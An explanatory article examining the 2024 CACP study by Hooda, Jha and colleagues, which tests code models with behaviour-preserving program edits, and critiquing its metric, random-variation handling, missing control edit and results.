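# Somesh Jha and colleagues on whether large code models understand programming concepts

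## The question and the concepts behind it

A code model is a large language model used to write, complete or repair programs. Developers usually report how good a model is by its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of programming problems with unit tests. A unit test automatically checks that a program gives the right output for a given input. The score is the share of problems for which the model's program passes every test.

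In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2024), six researchers from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Google, including the computer-security researcher Somesh Jha, argued that this number explains little about why a model fails. They wrote that a completion may fail because of confusing variable names, unusual branching, the size of the program or a hard algorithm. Each of these lowers the score in the same way, so a practitioner cannot use it to predict where the model will fail next. The researchers proposed a test called CACP (Counterfactual Analysis for Programming Concept Predicates), which edits a program without changing what it does and checks whether the model still completes it correctly.

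### Completing a program, and scoring the result

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It completes a program the same way, starting from a description in English and perhaps the first lines of code. It doesn't run the program as it writes. The model has learned from its training text which tokens tend to follow which, and the dispute is over how much else it has learned.

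Hooda and colleagues took their programs from three benchmarks. HumanEval comes from OpenAI, where Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote 164 new problems by hand, because the public code on which models train already contains solutions to many published ones. The model gets the first line of a Python function and a docstring, the comment that states what the function should do. An average of 7.7 unit tests per problem then settles whether the function works. The score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests, averaged over the problems. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n attempts at each problem (200 in their experiments), counted the c attempts that passed, and computed

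pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all fail. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain share of attempts that pass.

Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem, a figure that later models have long since passed. Its success rate varied widely between problems. On three example problems in the paper, a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The easiest was to add one to every number in a list, and the hardest was to undo a scheme that shifts letters around in groups of three. The overall score does not show why Codex failed. Chen and colleagues investigated that separately and reported that Codex had trouble with descriptions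 of long chains of operations and with attaching the right operation to the right variable.

Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). It has 974 Python problems for beginning programmers, each with three tests, and half of the reference solutions are five lines or shorter. Crowd workers wrote the problems, and some were poorly specified. For example, one was to find the number of squares in a rectangle, with no further detail. The team edited or discarded the poor ones. On 100 problems that appear in both the original and edited sets, the same model's success rate rose from 63% to 79%. Sixteen points of apparent failure had therefore come from how the problems were worded, which the original score alone would not show.

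The third benchmark, CodeContests, is much harder. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, gathered problems from programming competitions, largely from the website Codeforces. A competitor has to work out the task from several paragraphs of story, find an algorithm fast enough for the time limit, and write a whole program, which a server then runs on hidden tests. Li and colleagues also found that earlier datasets had so few tests that 30 to 60% of the programs that passed them all were wrong. They reduced this rate to 4% by generating more tests. CACP also judges completions by unit tests, so it has the same weakness, especially on MBPP, which has three tests per problem.

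### Control flow, data flow and names

The function below counts how often each number occurs in a list of lists. It is a slightly shortened version of an MBPP solution that Hooda and colleagues use as an example.

```python
def frequency_lists(list1):
    list1 = [item for sublist in list1 for item in sublist]
    dic_data = {}
    for num in list1:
        if num in dic_data:
            dic_data[num] += 1
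        else:
            dic_data[num] = 1
    return dic_data
```

If the input is `[[1, 2], [2]]`, the second line flattens it to `[1, 2, 2]`. The third line creates an empty table, and the loop then goes through the numbers one at a time. If a number is already in the table, the loop adds one to its count; otherwise it adds the number with a count of 1. The function returns `{1: 1, 2: 2}`.

Control flow is the order in which the statements run, including which branch of a condition the program takes. Here the program takes the `else` branch for the first two numbers and the `if` branch for the third. A programmer could negate the condition to `if num not in dic_data` and swap the two branches without changing how the function behaves. A programmer could also swap the second and third lines, since neither uses what the other produces. The third line must come before the loop, because it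 creates the table that the loop uses.

Data flow is how a program stores values in variables and where it later uses them. A def-use chain ("def" for definition) is one assignment together with the later places that use the assigned value. The name `list1` belongs to two chains. It first stands for the input, which the program uses once, on the right-hand side of the second line, and then for the flattened list, which the loop uses. Renaming the flattened list to `flat` in both the second and fourth lines doesn't change what the program does, but renaming it only in the second line makes the loop use the unflattened input, and the program crashes.

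Variable names are arbitrary labels in Python, so the function still returns the same counts if a programmer replaces `dic_data` with `vaRuM` everywhere. The names matter only to whoever reads or continues the code.

Hooda and colleagues call a property of this sort a programming-concept predicate. Two examples are "these two statements can be swapped" and "the value assigned here may be the value used there." A program satisfies a predicate if the predicate holds in every possible execution. Hooda and colleagues also name data types as a classical theme, but they do not test it because, they say, Python is weakly typed. Python is more usually described as dynamically typed, meaning that it checks types while a program runs and does not require the programmer to declare them in the code. An edit aimed at types therefore has little to change.

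### What the authors mean by understanding

Each of these concepts implies that some edit does not change a program's behaviour, and the working definition of understanding builds on this. If a model understands that variable names do not affect what a program does, it should still complete the program correctly after a renaming whenever it did so before. The CACP score measures how often a model fails to do so.

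To succeed equally on two versions of a program, a model may have to detect what changed and write different code for each. The paper opens with the example of a function that finds the largest sum along a path through a triangle of numbers. At one point the function compares two neighbouring numbers and, if the left one is greater, adds it. StarCoder, an openly available code model, continued this correctly. The authors then changed the comparison from `>` to `<=`, so that the first branch now had to add the right-hand number. StarCoder wrote the same continuation as before, which was now wrong.

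Understanding in this sense concerns what a model does. Two other things are also called understanding, and a model can have one of the three without the others. One is the ability to explain. A model could repeat the textbook statement that renaming a variable is harmless, and even give good reasons for it, yet still go wrong when it has to continue a renamed program, while a model that could explain nothing might continue it correctly. The other is an internal representation, a pattern in the numbers inside the model that tracks, for instance, which variable currently holds which value. Finding one requires examining the model's internals, whereas CACP needs only black-box access to the final output. A model might have such a representation and not use it when it writes the next line, so a failure on CACP does not show that the representation is missing, nor does a success show that it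 is there.

Behavioural tests also differ from one another. In 2021, Austin and colleagues had already tested whether their models could predict a program's output for a given input. Even the largest models generally could not, which the researchers saw as a large gap between what the models were doing and "understanding". But predicting output also requires accurate step-by-step calculation, so a model could track every def-use chain correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong.

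The definition fits variable names less well than some other concepts. Programmers choose names to tell readers what a variable is for, so a person who sees `vaRuM` instead of `dic_data` loses a clue, even though the program runs as before. A model that does worse after the renaming may have lost the same clue, without mistaking names for something that affects execution. Swapping two independent lines removes no such clue, so a failure there is harder to excuse. However, a model that ignored statement order altogether would also be unaffected by the swap, though it would presumably fail many unit tests for other reasons. Hooda and colleagues write that a completion model ought to be sensitive to statement order, but the swap checks only cases where order is irrelevant.

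### The authors and where the idea came from

Ashish Hooda, the first author, did most of the work as an intern at Google Research. Mihai Christodorescu and Aaron Wilson were at Google Research, Miltiadis Allamanis at Google DeepMind and Kassem Fawaz at Wisconsin. Jha, the last author, had a post at both Wisconsin and Google. The group put out a first version in February 2024, in which Hooda and colleagues used the subtitle "A Black-box Approach". On 23 July Hooda and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna, now subtitled "Counterfactual Analysis for Code Predicates". The conference version adds results for OpenAI's GPT-4, a check on how much the point at which the program breaks off matters, and a small experiment on repairing faulty code. (Its abstract still speaks of ten models, although GPT-4 made eleven.)

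Jha came to the subject from computer security. A biography for a talk by Jha, *Trustworthy Machine Learning (TML)*, lists work on security protocols, intrusion detection and malicious code, and more recently on privacy and adversarial machine learning, the study of how an attacker can make a learning system go wrong. On 26 January 2024, shortly before the first version of the paper came out, Jha lectured at the University of Notre Dame. Mendoza College of Business' *Ten Years Hence Lecture* (2024) gives the title as "Trustworthy Machine Learning and the Security Mindset". According to The Observer's *Wisconsin professor cautions against adversarial machine learning, generative AI*, Jha told students that learning systems require a security mindset and that "it's not enough to just look at accuracy". The report's examples are Tesla crashes, a biased tool for sorting résumés and the loss of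 accuracy that comes with privacy protection. It doesn't mention code models, so the lecture suggests Jha's general outlook but isn't a comment on the paper.

An earlier study that Jha co-wrote is much closer to CACP. In *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) tried to mislead models by editing programs without changing their behaviour. The study appeared in conference proceedings in 2022, with Jordan Henkel as first author. The models predicted a function's name from its body, a task that Allamanis had helped to introduce; they did not write code. In one example, a model called code2seq correctly predicted `indexOfTarget`, but predicted `search` after the researchers added a few logging statements.

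The researchers used eight such edits, including inserting code that never runs, adding a print statement, renaming a variable and wrapping the function in an error handler. For each program, an algorithm tried the edits, used the model's gradients (which show how a change of input affects its error) to choose the most damaging word to insert, and kept the worst result. They measured success by F1, a score that rises with the number of words a predicted name shares with the true one and falls with missing or surplus words. On one Java dataset, a single edit lowered the F1 of a simple sequence model from 37.8 to 23.3 and that of code2seq from 41.4 to 24.6. The edits that inserted new text did the most harm. For the sequence model, the error handler alone lowered F1 by 9.4 points and renaming one local variable lowered it by 2.2, while unrolling a loop had no effect. After training on edited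 programs, the sequence model scored 32.0 under attack and 40.7 without one, slightly above its original 37.8.

This is a security researcher's experiment, in which an attacker who can see inside the model looks for the worst case. A drop of fourteen points shows that the models were easy to fool, but not which concept they lacked, since an extra print statement tests no concept in particular. Hooda and colleagues, who cite the 2022 version, make the same distinction. Their edits have to change the program along one concept and as little else as possible, so that a failure on the edited version can be traced to that concept.

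## How the test edits programs and scores the model

CACP starts from a reference solution, the correct program that a benchmark supplies with each problem. A script applies one mutation rule to it, and Hooda and colleagues run the rewritten program to confirm that it still passes the problem's tests. They then cut off the original and rewritten programs at the same place. This leaves a counterfactual pair, two unfinished programs that differ by one edit. The model completes each one separately, given the English description of the task. The researchers join each completion to its unfinished program and run the tests on both finished programs.

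Jha and colleagues used unit tests to score completions. They had considered scoring a completion by how closely its text resembles the reference solution, but that would penalise a model for solving the problem correctly in a different way.

### What an edit has to satisfy

The researchers adapted three requirements from earlier work on explaining machine-learning models' mistakes. The first, which they call correctness, is that both unfinished programs must have at least one completion that solves the task. Running the mutated solution checks this, because the part they cut off is such a completion.

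A mutated program is valid if it follows Python's grammar and is "natural", meaning similar to programs that people produce. The naturalness of some renamed programs is doubtful. Hooda and colleagues replace names with random strings such as `vaRuM`, and point out that such names occur in obfuscated and minified programs, where a tool has changed the names to hide how the code works or to save space. But developers seldom ask a model to finish such code, and it rarely comes with a clear description in English.

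Specificity means that an edit changes one concept and nothing else, which is strictly impossible. Joining any two predicates that a program satisfies with "and" or "or" produces a third, so every program satisfies infinitely many. If an edit makes predicate p false and leaves q true, it also makes "p and q" false, so it changes at least two predicates. Hooda and colleagues therefore ask only that an edit affect a minimal set of predicates. They enforce this by restricting each mutation, but they do not measure how small the set is. Negating a condition, for example, also changes the comparison operator, and a model could fail because of the operator itself.

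### The mutations

If-Else Flip negates the condition of an `if` statement and swaps the two branches. When a condition has several parts, the script applies De Morgan's law, which turns the negation of "a and b" into "not a or not b". It skips conditions with a method call that might change the program's state. The test cuts the program off directly after the condition, so the model has to write both branches, and a continuation that suits one version is usually wrong for the other.

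Independent Swap exchanges two blocks of statements that do not depend on each other. Ren, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Programming Comprehension in Large Language Models through Code Generation*, reused the same edits and specified that the two statements must not assign the same variable and that neither may use a variable the other assigns. These conditions cover only variables. Many competition programs read their input line by line, and two lines that each read a number meet the conditions, but swapping them gives each variable the wrong number. The test run on the mutated solution is meant to catch such cases. Both blocks must lie in the first 75% of the program, and the model writes the last 25%. The same completion is correct for both versions, so the model can complete the swapped program just as it would the original.

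Def-Use Break renames a variable throughout its second def-use chain. In `frequency_lists`, it renames the flattened list from `list1` to `abcd`, so a model that writes the loop has to use `abcd`. The researchers again cut off the last 25% of the program and require only that some of the renamed chain come before the cut.

Under that rule, a model could still complete `frequency_lists` without following the renamed chain. The paper's full version of the function has eleven lines, so a cut at 75% falls after the eighth. The loop over `abcd` starts on the fourth line, and none of the last three lines mentions the list. In the paper's diagram of this example, both versions stop just before the loop, where the model does have to choose between the names. Hooda and colleagues do not say how many pairs leave the model no such choice. Any such pairs would lower the score and make the model look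 better at data flow than it is.

The last kind of edit renames variables throughout the program, again with a cut at 75%. It has two variants. One uses random five-character strings, which only removes the clues that names give. The other shuffles the existing names, which adds false clues. In `frequency_lists`, for example, the empty table becomes `item` and the number in the loop becomes `key`. The script doesn't rename function parameters.

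Few solutions reuse a variable name for a second purpose, and many have no `if`–`else` statement, so the number of pairs varies widely:

| Mutation | Pairs from HumanEval and MBPP | Pairs from CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Random names | 724 | 1,000 |
| Shuffled names | 724 | 1,000 |
| Independent Swap | 624 | 1,000 |
| If-Else Flip | 103 | 1,000 |
| Def-Use Break | 22 | 277 |

### One pair worked through

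The triangle function on which StarCoder failed is called `max_path_sum`. It starts at the second row from the bottom and works upwards, adding to each number the larger of the two numbers below it, so that the answer ends up at the top. Here is the mutated version with StarCoder's completion, in a slightly simplified form that calls the two lower numbers `left` and `right`:

```python
def max_path_sum(rows):
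    for r in reversed(range(len(rows) - 1)):
        for c in range(r + 1):
            left, right = rows[r + 1][c], rows[r + 1][c + 1]
            if left <= right:
                # StarCoder's completion starts here
                rows[r][c] += left
            else:
                rows[r][c] += right
    return rows[0][0]
```

For a triangle with `[1]` as its top row and `[3, 5]` as its bottom row, the program with the original `>` takes the `else` branch, adds 5 to 1 and correctly returns 6. In the mutated program, the condition is true because 3 is less than or equal to 5, so StarCoder's first branch adds 3 and the function returns 4. This program always adds the smaller neighbour, so it computes the smallest path sum instead of the largest.

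StarCoder could have passed by swapping the two lines of arithmetic. It could also have added `max(left, right)` in both branches, which is correct whatever the condition is. A pass on both versions therefore doesn't prove that a model took the condition into account. The failure is more informative, since StarCoder wrote the same branches for two opposite conditions.

### From pairs to a score

For each pair, Hooda and colleagues compute a mutation effect (ME):

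ME = |A(h, x′, M(h, x′)) − A(h, x, M(h, x))|

Here h is the description of the task, x is the original unfinished program and x′ is its mutated twin. M is the model, so M(h, x) is the completion it writes for x. A is 1 if the completed program passes all the tests and 0 if it fails any. For `max_path_sum`, StarCoder passed on the original and failed on the twin, so the effect is |0 − 1| = 1. If a model passes on both, the effect is 0.

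The researchers average these values over all pairs for one mutation to get the average mutation effect (AME). They exclude pairs in which the model failed on both versions, because two failures reveal little about the concept. A lower AME is supposed to indicate better understanding.

The vertical bars make every difference positive, so AME also counts a problem that the model solves only after the mutation. Suppose that a model attempts 100 problems, with these results:

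| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| Solved in both versions | 50 |
| Solved only in the original | 10 |
| Solved only after the mutation | 8 |
| Never solved | 32 |

The model solved 68 problems at least once, and its result changed on 18 of them. AME is therefore 18/68, or 26%. But the model solved 60 of the original programs and 58 of the mutated ones, so its pass rate fell by only two points.

AME is thus not a drop in accuracy, although Hooda and colleagues treat it as one when they report "accuracy drops up to 33%" in their conclusion. They compare AME to the average treatment effect, a standard statistical measure of how much an intervention changes an outcome. That measure keeps plus and minus signs, so gains and losses offset each other. In the example it would be −2/68, or about −3%. AME can't show whether the models' results changed mostly for the worse.

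An earlier benchmark, *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), measured the two quantities separately. It tested code models with more than 30 kinds of small change to the description or the code. One of its scores, Robust Drop, is the fall in the pass rate as a share of the original pass rate. Another, Robust Relative, is the share of all problems on which the result changes in either direction. With one edited version per problem, the example above gives a Robust Drop of 2/60, or 3%, and a Robust Relative of 18%. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) argues for reporting both because a drop score hides changes on individual problems.

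Both kinds of change are relevant to whether a model understands programming concepts. Passing only when the variables have random names is hardly evidence that a model knows names are irrelevant. But the drop is more useful to someone deciding whether to use the model on unusual code, who will mainly want to know how many more failures to expect.

AME also depends on how many problems a model solves. Suppose a stronger model solved 80 problems in both versions and changed its result on 18, the same number as the weaker model. Its AME would be 18/98, or 18%, compared with 26% for the weaker model. If stronger models have lower AMEs, part of the difference may come from their larger denominator.

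### Random variation

A model's result can also change for reasons unrelated to the edit. Many models choose each token partly at random, so a model may pass on its first attempt at a program and fail on its second. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Hooda and colleagues report that they set it to 0 "to have deterministic results", since a model should then always choose the most probable token. If that worked, one completion per program would be enough.

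The paper's figures do not fit one completion per program. For Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, the AME for Def-Use Break on HumanEval and MBPP is 6.50%, based on at most 22 pairs. If each pair counts as either 0 or 1, no combination gives 6.50%. The closest are one change among 15 pairs, which gives 6.67%, and one among 16, which gives 6.25%.

In the February 2024 version of the paper, Hooda and colleagues wrote in the caption to the results table that they averaged accuracy over ten completions per problem. A pair can then count as 0.1 or 0.2, which would explain 6.50% as a total of 1.3 over 20 pairs. Other figures in the same column also fit, since 15.88% is 2.7 over 17 pairs and 21.88% is 3.5 over 16. The conference version no longer mentions ten completions, but it has the same figures for the same ten models. The completions can't all have been identical, because then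 every pair would again count as 0 or 1.

Completions can differ even at temperature 0. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) describes giving ChatGPT each problem five times at that setting. On 18% of HumanEval problems and 44% of CodeContests problems, no test produced the same output from all five programs. Suggested causes include rounding in the arithmetic and the way graphics chips divide up the work. Correctness varied much less. Only 1.8% of the CodeContests problems had one program that passed every test and another that passed none. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different programs per experiment at temperature 0, all correct. Both studies used commercial models over the internet, and an openly available model such as StarCoder, run on a single machine, may well vary less.

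The amount of variation makes a great difference to the score. Imagine a model that has a 50% chance of passing on every problem, whether or not the program has been through a mutation, and whose attempts are independent of each other. This model is completely insensitive to the edit. Yet if it makes ten attempts at each version, it will seldom pass exactly as often on one as on the other. The expected gap between the two pass rates is

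C(20, 10) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.18,

so the model would get an AME of about 18%. With 100 attempts at each version, the figure would fall to about 6%. With a single attempt it would be 67%, since of the three equally likely outcomes that include a pass, two are a pass on one version and a failure on the other.

This is close to the worst case. If a model always solves some problems and never solves others, random variation adds nothing to AME. Real models lie in between, but the paper does not report how much the ten completions differed, so we can't tell where. Hooda's doctoral dissertation, *Robustness of Multi-Component Machine Learning Systems* (2025), includes the study as a chapter and repeats the temperature setting and the figures, but does not give the number of completions.

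A comparison with the later study by Ren and colleagues suggests how much such details may matter. Their Concept Consistency Score is the share of pairs on which a model gets the same result both times, again leaving out pairs with two failures, so it is in effect 100% minus AME. Code Llama 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained further on code, scored 24.8%, or an AME of about 75%. In the 2024 test, no mutation gave the same model an AME above 33%. Both studies used the same three benchmarks and kinds of edit, but Ren and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, make the edits, tested on half of the problems, and defined their score on one completion per version. They used temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6 for their other scores. Random variation could account for much of the gap, but neither study measured it.

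### The missing placebo

CACP has no control edit that changes a program's text without touching any of the concepts. Like a placebo in a drug trial, such an edit would help show whether a model's output changes for reasons other than the concept being tested. In ReCode, Wang and colleagues made edits that could serve this purpose, such as inserting blank lines, replacing spaces with tabs and splitting the longest line in two. They also remarked that an extra space is sometimes enough to make a model write something completely different.

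An AME of 20% for If-Else Flip would be weak evidence that a model has trouble with control flow if a placebo edit gave an AME of 15%, but much stronger evidence if the placebo gave 2%. Comparing the two effects would account for random variation and for a model's sensitivity to any change in the text, such as when it has memorised a published solution and can't continue it correctly once the text differs.

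Independent Swap is the closest thing to a placebo in the data because it changes the program's text but not the correct completion. StarCoder's AME for it on HumanEval and MBPP was 7.47%. Renaming uses the same 75% cut and largely the same problems, so random variation probably adds no more than about that much to StarCoder's renaming scores. This limit doesn't apply to If-Else Flip, where the cut can come much earlier and may leave the model far more to write.

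## What the models did in 2024

Hooda and colleagues ran eleven models on 6,474 pairs, about two-thirds of them from CodeContests. The tables below give the conference version's results for six of the models. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. PaLM 2-S* is a version of Google's PaLM 2 with further training on code. "Original" is the percentage of unmutated programs the model completed correctly, and the other columns give the AME in percent.

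HumanEval and MBPP:

| Model | Original | Swap | Random names | Shuffled names | Def-use | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 66.04 | 7.47 | 16.86 | 19.42 | 5.00 | 21.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.20 | 13.45 | 24.58 | 29.08 | 21.88 | 25.18 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.37 | 5.54 | 14.37 | 19.81 | 6.50 | 20.83 |
| Code Llama 34B | 72.65 | 4.76 | 12.55 | 15.14 | 7.62 | 17.09 |
| PaLM 2-S* | 70.01 | 6.51 | 12.31 | 19.74 | 11.90 | 16.09 |
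| GPT-4 | 88.94 | 1.57 | 6.43 | 7.21 | 4.76 | 5.95 |

CodeContests:

| Model | Original | Swap | Random names | Shuffled names | Def-use | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 43.75 | 6.43 | 16.90 | 21.18 | 22.92 | 30.93 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.75 | 13.24 | 29.14 | 25.38 | 34.07 | 29.72 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40.18 | 9.14 | 17.19 | 18.20 | 26.04 | 28.58 |
| Code Llama 34B | 49.55 | 7.04 | 16.53 | 18.09 | 26.60 | 32.02 |
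| PaLM 2-S* | 47.28 | 5.48 | 13.22 | 15.59 | 18.25 | 29.37 |
| GPT-4 | 67.83 | 5.05 | 11.25 | 16.48 | 21.58 | 14.89 |

StarCoder reached 66% in the "Original" column because it usually had the first three-quarters of a correct solution to continue, so the column is not a benchmark score. When the model had to write whole functions, it solved 33.6% of HumanEval and 52.7% of MBPP, as its developers, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, reported in *StarCoder* (2023).

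### Swaps did least, flips did most

On CodeContests, swapping independent statements had the smallest effect of all the mutations on every model. On the easier benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, it had the smallest effect on nine of the eleven models. The exceptions, StarCoder and Code Llama 7B, had lower figures for Def-Use Break, but these benchmarks supplied only 22 pairs for that mutation. One changed pair moves the AME by about five points, and GPT-4's 4.76% matches a single change in 21 pairs. Hooda and colleagues attribute the low def-use effects on these benchmarks to the small number of pairs, but a small sample makes a figure unreliable and is no reason to expect a low one.

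Flips on CodeContests had an effect of between 26% and 33% on every model except GPT-4. For nine of the eleven models, no other mutation on CodeContests had a larger effect. The largest effect in the study was 34.07%, for Llama 2 7B on Def-Use Break.

The effects were generally larger when the correct completion had to change more. A swap requires no change, a renaming changes only the names, and a flip usually changes both branches. Most of these models did well on swaps and badly on flips, as would a model that tends to write the usual ending for a familiar problem.

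### Size and training on code

Larger models were less sensitive to renaming. With random names on CodeContests, Llama 2's AME fell from 29.14% at 7 billion parameters to 23.78% at 13 billion and 17.19% at 70 billion. Code Llama and PaLM 2 also improved with size.

Hooda and colleagues write that control flow and data flow show a similar trend. This is true of swaps, but the flips on CodeContests, which make up most of the flip data, hardly support it. Llama 2's flip effect there was 29.72% at the smallest size and 28.58% at the largest. Code Llama's rose from 26.95% at 7 billion parameters to 32.53% at 13 billion and 32.02% at 34 billion, and PaLM 2's rose from 26.43% to 27.31%. With about 400 solved pairs per model, these increases could be due to chance, but there is no clear improvement either.

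Part of the improvement on renaming also comes from the larger model solving more programs, which increases the denominator of its AME. Multiplying a model's AME by its original accuracy gives a rough estimate of the share of all programs on which its result changed. The true share is somewhat higher, because the models solved some programs only after the mutation. For random names on CodeContests, the estimate is about the same for Llama 2 7B (7.2%) and Llama 2 70B (6.9%), although the larger model solved many more programs, most of which stayed solved. For flips, the estimate rises from 7.4% for the 7B model to 11.5% for the 70B model.

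Code Llama is Llama 2 with further training on code, so comparing the two at the same size shows what that training did. At 7 billion parameters, all five effects on CodeContests were lower in Code Llama, and the effect of Def-Use Break fell most, from 34.07% to 20.23%. At 13 billion, the effects of swaps and both renamings were again lower, but the effect of flips rose from 29.52% to 32.53% and that of Def-Use Break from 23.98% to 29.40%. Hooda and colleagues likewise report that training on code helped with names but did not always help with control flow or data flow.

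### GPT-4

GPT-4 was by far the strongest model in the study. On HumanEval and MBPP, the effects on it ranged from 1.57% for swaps to 7.21% for shuffled names, mostly less than half the effects on the next-best model. Hooda and colleagues report that it was similar to the other models on CodeContests.

On three of the five mutations, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over PaLM 2-S*, which did slightly better on shuffled names and Def-Use Break and was less than half a point behind on swaps. But GPT-4's flip effect on CodeContests was 14.89%, about half that of the other models. The flip is the mutation that most directly requires a model to take a condition into account, and the ten other models, of all sizes, were within about six points of each other on it. GPT-4's result is the only clear sign in the 2024 data that a stronger model could do much better.

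### Common operators and memorised solutions

Hooda and colleagues also investigated whether StarCoder's failures on flips came from memorisation. A flip replaces a comparison operator with its opposite, and programmers use some operators much more often than others. The researchers counted how often each operator appeared in what they describe as StarCoder's training data, and compared the loss of correctness in each direction:

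| Common operator | Rarer opposite | How many times more common | Loss, common to rare (points) | Loss, rare to common (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `==` | `!=` | 3.9 | 13.21 | 7.37 |
| `>` | `<=` | 3.8 | 16.92 | 1.48 |
| `<` | `>=` | 2.2 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

Replacing `>` with `<=`, the change StarCoder failed to handle on `max_path_sum`, lowered correctness by 16.92 points, while the reverse change lowered it by 1.48. In all three rows, correctness fell more when the rarer operator replaced the more common one.

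With only three rows, the losses would line up this way one time in eight even if frequency had no influence. The size of the imbalance also doesn't predict the size of the gap. The first two rows have almost the same ratio, but the gap between the two directions is about 6 points in one and 15 in the other. The two directions also involve different programs, since a solution that originally contained `>` can only supply a change to `<=`. Programs in which the author chose the rarer operator may differ in other ways, such as having simpler branches.

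All six losses are lower than StarCoder's AME for flips (21.07% on the easier benchmarks and 30.93% on CodeContests). They may therefore be net changes, in which gains offset some failures, or averages that include programs StarCoder never solved. If they are net changes, they are the study's best evidence that flips did more harm than good, which AME cannot show.

The source of the operator counts is also a problem. For StarCoder's training data, Hooda and colleagues cite *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (Husain, Wu and colleagues, 2019). CodeSearchNet is a collection of about six million functions in six programming languages, built for research on finding code with English queries. But StarCoder's developers, Li and colleagues, trained it only on The Stack, a much larger collection of openly licensed code from GitHub, and then trained it further on the Python part. Either the citation is wrong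 or Hooda and colleagues counted operators in the wrong dataset. Li and colleagues also give the model's size as 15.5 billion parameters, while the 2024 results list 13 billion.

A recount would probably give similar ratios, because both collections are public code from GitHub and `>` is likely to outnumber `<=` in any large sample of it. But the analysis is then about how common an operator is in Python generally. A model can be worse at rare forms because it was trained on fewer examples of them, without having memorised any particular program.

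The operator counts do not test whether the models memorised the benchmark solutions themselves. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched The Stack for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. They first compared the text character by character, then ran the 500 closest matches for each solution through a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names. By one method or the other, they found a perfect match for 18.9% of the HumanEval solutions and 20.8% of the MBPP ones, even though the dataset's creators had tried to remove them. Without the matched problems, StarCoderBase, the model from which StarCoder was made, scored 22.6% instead of 30.5% on HumanEval and 33.8% instead of 41.6% on MBPP.

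StarCoderBase's advantage on the MBPP problems with a match in The Stack probably came from training on the solutions, not from those problems being easier. Riddell and colleagues looked at two families of models trained on another dataset, and those models generally did worse on the matched problems than on the rest.

*The Fault in our Stars* (2024) comes to the opposite conclusion for HumanEval. A tool for detecting copied code found hardly any copies of the reference solutions in StarCoder's output, and a search of The Stack did not turn up the original benchmark. This is partly compatible with what Riddell and colleagues found, because they counted any matching program, and many programmers will independently write the same three-line function. One of their near matches was between a function that checks a graph and an MBPP solution that checks whether all the numbers in a list are different.

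Memorised solutions could raise a model's AME for every mutation, regardless of how well it understood the concept. Comparing the AME on problems with and without a match in the training data would test this directly, but Hooda and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

### Whether the mutations measure different things

If each mutation tests a separate concept, one mutation shouldn't be especially likely to change the result on a program just because another does. Hooda and colleagues calculated the correlations between four of the mutations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two kinds of renaming had a correlation of 0.48. The other pairs ranged from 0.05, for swaps and flips, to 0.30, for swaps and random names. The researchers took the low values as a sign that the mutations are specific to their concepts.

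Random variation in the measurements would also produce low correlations. The two renamings test the same concept on the same programs, yet their correlation was only 0.48. By comparison, the 0.30 correlation between swaps and random names is fairly high for two supposedly unrelated concepts. For some programs, any change to the text may be enough to alter a model's result.

The correlations leave out Def-Use Break, the mutation that most needed the check. It gives a variable a random five-character name in part of the program, so a model might fail because the name is strange rather than because it failed to track the value. On CodeContests, Def-Use Break had a larger effect than random renaming on ten of the eleven models, although it renames only one def-use chain. This would be expected if the difficulty lay in data flow, because the old name is still in the program, holding an earlier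 value, and a model may use it by mistake. But the 277 programs that reuse a variable in this way may also be longer or harder than the rest. Running the random renaming on the same 277 programs would have separated the two explanations.

### Earlier cuts and code repair

In the first of two further experiments that varied the task, Hooda and colleagues cut the same programs at different points and gave them to StarCoder. It correctly completed 60.1% of the original programs when given 80 to 100% of each one, and 32.8% when given 40 to 60%. As the cut moved earlier, the AME rose from 12.4% to 18.7% for random names and from 17.7% to 21.4% for shuffled names.

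The published figures for the other two mutations look wrong, most likely because the two columns were exchanged in the second and third rows. From the earliest cut to the latest, the published swap effect is 8.0%, 25.0% and 19.6%, and the def-use effect is 26.0%, 6.0% and 4.0%. Switching the values back gives 8.0%, 6.0% and 4.0% for swaps and 26.0%, 25.0% and 19.6% for def-use breaks, which agrees with StarCoder's results in the main experiment.

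Hooda and colleagues conclude that AME is more stable than accuracy and measures understanding regardless of how hard the task is. AME is more stable in points, since accuracy changed by 27 points and no AME changed by more than about 6. The difference is smaller in proportion, since accuracy fell by nearly half, while the AME for random names rose by half and the AME for swaps doubled on the corrected figures. The difficulty of the completion therefore does affect AME.

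The corrected figures help with flips because part of the flip effect could come from the earlier cut. But StarCoder's swap effect was 8% even when the model saw only about half of the program, compared with 31% for flips on CodeContests. Unless most of the flipped programs were cut off much earlier than halfway, the inverted condition itself must account for a good part of the difference.

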